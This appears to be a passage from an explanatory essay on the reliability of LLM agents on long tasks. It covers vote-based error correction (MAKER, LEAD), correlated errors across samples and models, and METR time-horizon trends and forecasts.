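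The expected number of calls is about s × k/(2p − 1), so the cost grows roughly as s × ln s. Giving each call m moves instead of one multiplies the total cost by about 1/p^(m−1), because a longer answer is more likely to contain an error that wastes its vote. At 99% accuracy per move and the same k, the total cost is 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

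To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of moves and projected the cost of a 95% chance of success. These are five of the ten estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*:

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
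| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

They picked GPT-4.1 mini, because the service that hosted the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less dependable. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The researchers gave the model a lot of help by dividing the task into steps in advance and including in every prompt a rule that solves the puzzle: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, the company behind the research, describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether model calls can follow a procedure for that long. The calls succeeded by such a wide margin that pⁿ is useless for forecasting how a system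 that votes will perform.

A smaller experiment left more of the planning to the model. Agents voted on how to split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, then voted on the answers. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit by five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit by six-digit ones.

### Errors that recur within a step

The formula for k assumes that every sample has an independent chance of being right. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence, because a sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing no such moves even if 0.03% of moves went wrong both times. At that rate, a million moves would include about 300 of them.

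The full run contained more double errors than the one or two at most expected if errors were independent. MAKER reduced their number by discarding suspicious answers. It rejected answers longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate jumped from about 0.1% to about 10% once an answer passed about 700. It also rejected badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. The format check caught some wrong answers too, since it required the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

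One move needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg, when the top disk was disk 2. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as rivals. If they had written the same position, the wrong move would have been harder to beat.

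### Steps the model usually gets wrong

If the right answer isn't the most common one, more votes make it less likely to win. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. By MAKER's formula, the right answer wins 40% of the time if the winner needs a lead of one vote, 23% if it needs three and 2% if it needs ten.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. As in the MAKER experiment, the prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle.

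On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, which voting can correct. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. It usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones. Using a separate call for every move makes such an error permanent, because the next call receives only the corrupted board.

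LEAD first samples several answers for the current move alone and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model looks ahead by writing out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote for its answer to the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

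Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard as the first move of an answer can be easy as the second. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in 50% of samples that started at that move, 74% of those that started one move earlier, and all of those that started two moves earlier. In the samples that started one move earlier, it also got the preceding move right 74% of the time, so the same samples probably failed on both moves, and LEAD's filter would remove them.

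The table gives success rates on Checkers Jumping over 50 runs. Both methods required a lead of three votes.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
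| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every 288-move puzzle but no 255-move puzzle. A curve on which success falls with length cannot fit these results. GPT-5.2's success depended on whether a puzzle contained a move at which the wrong answer usually won the vote.

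LEAD matched or beat ordinary voting in ten of the eleven cases, but for o4-mini with 13 checkers it used 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. It can also miss a hard move if all the one-move samples give the same wrong answer. This happened so often in the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of one-move samples to 70. For GPT-5.2, LEAD then used 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

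Combining sequences from different starting points mattered most. On the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 0% when LEAD used only sequences from the current position, and to 28% when LEAD did not look ahead past the current move.

A simpler remedy may be to number each checker. Pushkin and Abbé suspect this would make the board easier to copy, as it is in the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has a number. If so, poor notation accounts for part of the apparent limit on very small steps.

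### How often samples and models share a mistake

Work on other tasks shows that repeated samples often fail together. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gives a model two versions of the documents behind each question. A model was between 3 times (Mistral) and 10.7 times (Gemini) as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right.

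Runs that fail also tend to give the same wrong answer, which makes voting less effective. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models on following a path through an image and listing eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on the MATH-500 maths problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Taking eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 whether reasoning was on or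 off.

High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Althoubi, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports that Ding (2026) found GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

Voting across different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models, each about 82% accurate, judge how prediction markets should settle. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate. The errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and combining the models raised accuracy by only one percentage point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so using better models may not reduce the correlation.

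Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation between correlation and shared errors. If two models each have an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

If two models each have a 5% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models on true-or-false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. The benefit could be proportionally larger for agent steps with low error rates, where correlation accounts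 for most of the shared errors. At a 5% error rate, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems (17 of 330), more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The rate was 7.9% on programming problems. Voting could not solve any of these problems, because it can only select an answer that at least one model gave.

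### What a 1% shared error does

Suppose the earlier agent, with its 5% error rate per step, gives the same wrong answer in every sample at 1% of steps. At the other steps, its samples go wrong independently, at a rate that keeps the total at 5%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of the same form, with a "shared-failure state" that raises or lowers every voter's error rate together.

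| Votes per step | Step error, all errors independent | Success on 100 steps | Step error, 1% shared | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 48% | 1.47% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 98% | 1.01% | 36% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 1% | 37% |

Voting lengthens the agent's half-life about fivefold, from 13.5 steps to 69. Seven votes give nearly all of this gain, and with more votes the agent continues to behave like one with 99% accuracy per step.

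Shared errors need not be all-or-nothing to have this effect. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that each voter's answer depends partly on a hidden factor common to all of them and partly on private noise. If a is a voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of an unlimited majority is

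Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ).

If each vote is 95% accurate and the correlation is 0.5, voting can reach at most 99% accuracy, which matches the 1% error floor in the table. At a correlation of 0.78, the average that Chen estimated for hidden scores on MATH-500, the error floor would be 3.1%.

### The theorems' conditions

The proofs about unreliable gates need more than independence, and agents meet some of their conditions better than others.

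| Condition | MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi | Typical agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | Nearly, after discarding suspicious answers | Samples and models often share mistakes |
| Every part's error rate is low enough | Yes, though one move needed 18 votes | Not at steps where a wrong answer is the most common |
| Correction happens throughout | A vote at every move | Often only a check or a vote at the end |
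| Correct copies give identical outputs | One right move and one right position | Many acceptable actions |
| The procedure is right if nothing fails | The prompt contained it | The agent has to find it |

Agents can count votes more reliably than von Neumann's networks, whose voting gates fail as often as the gates they correct. MAKER counts votes and stores positions in ordinary software, which almost never errs, so its samples only have to be right more than half the time, or less often if the wrong answers differ from one another.

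*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies coding theory to groups of agents, uses MAKER as an example of the architecture it recommends but calls the match structural. Its theorems concern checks that either confirm a claim or leave it open, whereas MAKER's votes are random samples that can confirm a false claim with high confidence. It seems right to treat the older theorems the same way. They explain why MAKER's design works when its conditions hold, but they guarantee nothing about a new task until someone has measured how often MAKER's samples on that task fail together.

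Agents also need correction throughout a task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) took majority votes over complete runs of multi-step agents and gained at most two percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 for voting on single answers in earlier work. An early wrong action often led runs to the same wrong conclusion.

### Coding, tool use and actions with consequences

An agent fixing a bug does not choose from a set list of moves. At its fifth step, one sample might open a file, another might run the tests and a third might search for a function name, and all three could be sensible. A vote on exact actions would count them as three different answers. If 60% of samples are sensible but spread evenly over six actions, and the other 40% all make the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote with 40% against 10% for each sensible action.

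Voting works better when actions have a standard form. In *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026), choosing the most common of several tool calls sampled at each step was more accurate and more stable than asking the model to pick the best one. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of samples, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors were shared across samples. The paper describes voting as less suitable for agents that act by writing code, because their outputs vary so much.

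*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the vote with a second model that chooses among the candidates. This selector receives the task, the history and each proposed action, but not the reasoning behind it. It is instructed to mark down actions that have already failed and attempts to finish too early. Unlike a vote, a selector can choose a good action that only one sample proposed, but like any imperfect check, it can also reject the right one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model only to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and then counting votes as before.

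Grouping equivalent actions doesn't solve the problem of how to split the task. The agents in the multiplication experiment had to agree on a split before they could vote on its parts. If most samples misinterpret the user's request, the agents will agree on how to split the wrong task, and later votes will help them carry out that wrong task accurately.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, step-level voting works better than retries because it compares proposals before the agent acts. Voting over complete runs would mean making the payment several times, unless the agent can practise in a copy of the environment. LEAD's method is also harder to use here, because an agent can't know what a customer will reply in the way it can work out a puzzle's next eight positions from the rules.

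An agent can use disagreement among its samples to decide when to stop and ask. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of questions. In the example with a 1% shared error, requiring three samples to agree would stop nearly all the independent mistakes, but the agent would still make the wrong payment at the 1% of steps where every sample is wrong in the same way.

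## What falling error rates imply for progress in task length

People usually use the multiplicative model to show how quickly an agent fails, but it can also be solved for the length of the task. If an agent does each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

n = ln s / ln p.

| Per-step accuracy (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
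|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length at every success rate.

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that slow progress on short tasks can hide fast progress on long ones. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the 50% length by about ten. If the 50% length starts at one step and doubles at regular intervals, per-step accuracy after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t). The first doubling raises accuracy from 50% to 71%, but the seventh, from 64 steps to 128, raises it only from 98.9% to 99.5%.

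The algebra is right, but it doesn't explain why the error rate should keep halving at regular intervals. Voting across an agent's samples, for example, can't remove mistakes that all the samples share.

Ord similarly says that, for any survival curve, dividing the hazard rate by k at every task length makes every horizon k times as long. This is only generally true when the hazard is constant. Dividing the hazard by k raises the success rate at each length to the power 1/k. On a Weibull curve, this multiplies every horizon by k^(1/κ), so with a κ of 0.6, halving the hazard makes horizons 3.2 times as long. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.87, halving the hazard makes the 50% horizon 3.5 times as long but the 80% horizon only 2.5 times as long. If all horizons double together, the whole curve is stretching, which doesn't always mean that the hazard is falling by the same factor at every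 length.

### METR's trend

In March 2025, METR reported that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's enlarged task collection gave still shorter times, and METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months.

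| Published | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on the enlarged set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can check.

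The increase in horizon is still too large to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the hazard is constant, the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 1.2% to 0.04%, so accuracy per minute rose from about 98.8% to 99.96%, a small gain of the kind Sinha and colleagues describe.

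In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though it comes from different tasks.

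These results refute the conclusion that models generating text token by token can't do long tasks. The horizon grew about 27-fold in 20 months without the redesign that LeCun considered necessary. This growth didn't come from doing many short jobs in a row, because METR's long tasks have to be coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

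The formula pⁿ is consistent with this progress, because it sets no limit on how close p can get to 1. It still predicts that any particular agent will fail more often on longer tasks. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 27 hours, an agent would complete 36% of 40-hour tasks and 1.6% of 160-hour ones.

The trend also covers only some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

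### How long high reliability takes to follow

If the curve keeps its shape and progress continues, the 99% horizon will eventually reach the length that the 50% horizon has today. With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so the 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to reach that length. Ord estimated that this would take about four years, using the seven-month doubling time. The exact figure is 43 months, or 22 months at METR's new pace.

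| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 80% | Delay at 7 months / 3.6 months per doubling | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Delay at 7 months / 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.6 | 11 / 6 months | 6.1 | 43 / 22 months |
| Log-logistic (β = 0.87) | 2.3 | 16 / 8 months | 7.6 | 53 / 27 months |
| Weibull (κ = 0.6) | 2.7 | 19 / 10 months | 10.2 | 71 / 37 months |

The faster pace matters about as much as the choice of curve. At that pace, even the Weibull curve gives a shorter delay than the constant hazard did at the old pace. Each further nine of reliability takes one more year, instead of the two years in Ord's rule.

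Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well enough to test these delays, but METR has estimated 80% horizons. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 3.5 |

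All four gaps are wider than the 1.6 doublings that a constant hazard implies, and the widest is for the newest model. The 50% horizon reached about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and the 80% horizon passed an hour about a year later with Claude Opus 4.6. At the rate horizons grew that year, a constant hazard would have given a delay of less than six months.

This evidence for a flatter curve is weaker than it looks, because METR estimated both horizons from a log-logistic fit, which a few failures on easy tasks can flatten. Barry tried other reasonable methods for METR, and the largest changes he found would shrink the gap between the horizons for Opus 4.6 to about 1.9 doublings, close to what a constant hazard would give. The 80% horizons therefore don't establish which delay to expect at 99%.

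People can safely give an agent some tasks longer than its 99% horizon. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks belong to the reliable third can delegate them before the agent's average success rate reaches 99%.

### Evidence from real work

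AI companies have begun to publish success rates for tasks that their researchers delegate to agents. In October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the hazard is constant, this increase implies that the half-life doubles every 7.6 months, close to METR's old pace. With a κ of 0.6, it doubles every 4.6 months. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

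Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict extrapolations of METR's trend. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

The extrapolation seems to be a large part of the problem, because it puts the 80% horizon at about the length that METR's November report gives for the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon is 8.7 hours under a constant hazard and about 4 hours under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. OpenAI's figure is still 20 to 43 times shorter than these estimates, so Naam is right that METR's numbers don't carry over to messy work inside a company.

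OpenAI's results also suggest a much flatter curve than a constant hazard would produce. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four), a constant hazard puts the 80% horizon at 49 minutes, four times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes. But tasks that agents couldn't complete at any length would also flatten the curve. If one delegated task in six were impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, such as missing access or a badly written request, a constant hazard on the others would also give an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. In that case, fixing the requests would improve reliability more than waiting for the time horizon to double again.

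### Whether horizons grow faster than exponentially

If horizons grow exponentially, every doubling takes equally long. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that each doubling should be easier than the last, so that horizons eventually become infinite.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, describes the group's reasoning. At some point, an AI will be able to do any task that people can do, probably with a success rate above 80%, which will make its 80% horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before then.

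The group's model has a parameter for how much effort each doubling takes compared with the one before. At 0.85, all the remaining doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7, times as much effort as the next one. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and the inputs to research grow at a steady rate, the horizon becomes infinite in 24 months, whereas with a parameter of 1 it never does. In one set of the group's forecasts, raising the parameter from 0.85 to 1 delays superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034.

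Recovery from errors is a possible mechanism for the argument. A reader's comment under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes long projects as a loop of dividing the task, trying a part, and either trying again or revising the plan after a failure. The skills required, including noticing and correcting mistakes, are much the same for a one-year project as for a ten-year one. An agent that has mastered them might therefore be only slightly more likely to fail on a longer project.

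The three-state chain shows when this would work. With an error rate of q per step, a correction rate of r and a chance b that an uncorrected error becomes fatal, the half-life is about

(ln 2 / q) × (1 + r/b).

Suppose q halves every seven months and r/b doubles every seven months. While r/b is small, better recovery has little effect and the half-life doubles every seven months. Once r/b is large, both improvements contribute fully, and the doubling time falls to 3.5 months and stays there. Improving recovery can thus produce a period of faster-than-exponential growth, followed by exponential growth at a higher rate.

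An infinite horizon requires b to reach exactly zero. In the earlier example, success would then level off at 89%, so the 80% horizon would be infinite. The 99% horizon would be less than one step, because the first step fails 5% of the time. b might get very close to zero for work with reversible actions and good tests, but an agent that can send payments or delete data will sometimes make an error that it can't undo.

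*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that the argument from superintelligence partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth, that could equally be a reason to doubt that current progress leads there. Matching people also doesn't require an infinite horizon on METR's measure, since an AI that matched METR's human testers at every task length would have a 50% horizon of only 1.5 hours.

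METR's data don't support another common argument described in the same post, that successive doublings differ less in difficulty as tasks get longer. The easy doublings that Nguyen and Fithian found are between 2 and 30 minutes, and leading models have already passed them.

Exponential growth also has a simple explanation that involves no accumulation of errors. In a model discussed in Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a task consists of n_T subtasks of random difficulty, and an AI's ability is the highest of n_M draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its ability exceeds the hardest subtask. Any of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the success rate is

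n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is METR's log-logistic curve with a β of 1 and a 50% horizon of n_M subtasks. If n_M doubles at regular intervals, the horizon does too and never becomes infinite. Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons.

The record so far fits a single increase in the growth rate better than continual acceleration. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth then sped up to about tenfold per year, from threefold before 2024, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the January 2026 figures. Tenfold per year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November. If each doubling took 15% less time than the last, the pace should have risen noticeably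 between November and January, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

An early forecast was also too high. A commenter on tdo's page read the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was a little over one hour.

Even if growth does accelerate, recovery may not be the cause. The post on the January figures attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once such training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Another possible cause is AI's contribution to AI research, which could shorten doubling times even if agents never got better at correcting their errors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the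 past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI.

The AI Futures Project now relies less on the horizon argument. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because different assumptions lead to vastly different dates. They added two forecasts, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the second, partly because it depends much less on whether growth is faster than exponential.
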